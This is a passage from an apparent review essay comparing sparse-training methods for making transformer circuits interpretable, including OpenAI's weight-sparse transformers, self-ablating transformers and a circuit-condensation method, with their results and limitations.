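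Nobody has tested whether people understand the sparse models better. Draye and colleagues count heads and edges and show cleaner attention patterns, as the first papers on sparsemax did, but with far stronger causal evidence. They explain their use of short passages by saying that interpretability research usually works with short, controlled prompts and that texts of 64,000 tokens or more remain an open problem.

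### Removing weights instead of edges

OpenAI researchers had taken a more drastic approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and kept only the largest parameters after every step, until about one in a thousand was left. They then looked for the smallest circuits that could perform 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss.

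One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks every opening bracket, a head averages those marks over the whole text, and another head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that the list is nested. The averaging head attends almost equally to every token, so nearly all of its alignments are active, yet one sentence is enough to explain what it does. Fewer alignments would not make this circuit easier to understand, and a penalty on attention edges would make the model less likely to work this way.

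The researchers also used the explanation to predict a failure. If the model takes an average, a longer list should dilute the marks, and the model should fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. When they tested longer lists, the model failed as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. I have found few tests this demanding in work on sparse attention, where researchers have mostly checked explanations against answers the model had already given.

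A researcher needed about a day to understand a circuit, even for three tasks chosen because they looked simple. The models are also very inefficient to train, and the researchers could not scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping them interpretable. Draye and colleagues' method starts from an already trained model and has worked at 7 billion parameters. To explain existing dense models, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between the two, but they describe the results as preliminary.

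Later studies disagree about how far to trust sparse weights. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the small circuits don't reflect what the model computes. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines single weights over the full range of training data, because a part may do one thing on the task under study and something else on other text. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

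### Smaller circuits without more zeros

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. During training, gates let only the k most relevant neurons or attention units in a group stay active. They then removed the gates, leaving an ordinary dense transformer. The circuit for indirect object identification shrank from 79 edges to between 30 and 70, depending on the settings. A tighter limit didn't reliably give a smaller circuit. In one version, the circuit had 30 edges when k was 4 and 54 when k was 2.

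Ferrao and colleagues concluded that interpretability had improved while overall sparsity had fallen, so specialised parts may matter more than inactive ones. Their evidence that sparsity fell is weak. Their measure, the summed size of the model's weights, rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76, but weights can grow without fewer of them being zero. The smaller circuits do show that a limit can affect how a model's computation is organised even after the limit is removed.

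Performance fell more than in sparse post-training. Perplexity rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, an increase of 13% to 22%, and the models had only 3.6 million parameters.

### Shrinking one circuit at a time

Senthil Kumar's method comes closest to answering the objection that explaining a sparse model doesn't explain the original. It shrinks the circuit for a single behaviour and trains the model to match the original's predictions. The circuit's edges link whole components, such as one attention head to a later one. Each round removes up to 30% of the remaining edges, starting with the least important, and then trains a small add-on to the model with the original weights fixed. If accuracy falls by more than five percentage points, or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%, the method undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

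Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The circuits were smaller than those from the best existing search method in 30 of 32 cases, by 8.1 times on average. The same search without any training gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the gain came from changing the model rather than from a better search. Nineteen circuits were small enough to test every subset, and in 11 of them no edge could be removed.

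On indirect object identification, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, and earlier research had identified the roles of 17 of them. An equally accurate circuit in the original model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no known role. In 10 of the 11 cases where a comparison was possible, the condensed circuits also predicted the original model's mistakes better than circuits of the same size from the original model itself. This suggests that they preserve something of how the original works. But as Senthil Kumar acknowledges, training a model to give the same outputs doesn't force it to reach them in the same way, and only indirect object identification had a published circuit to check against. The method also has to be repeated for each new behaviour, whereas Draye and colleagues' training produces one sparse model for all of them.
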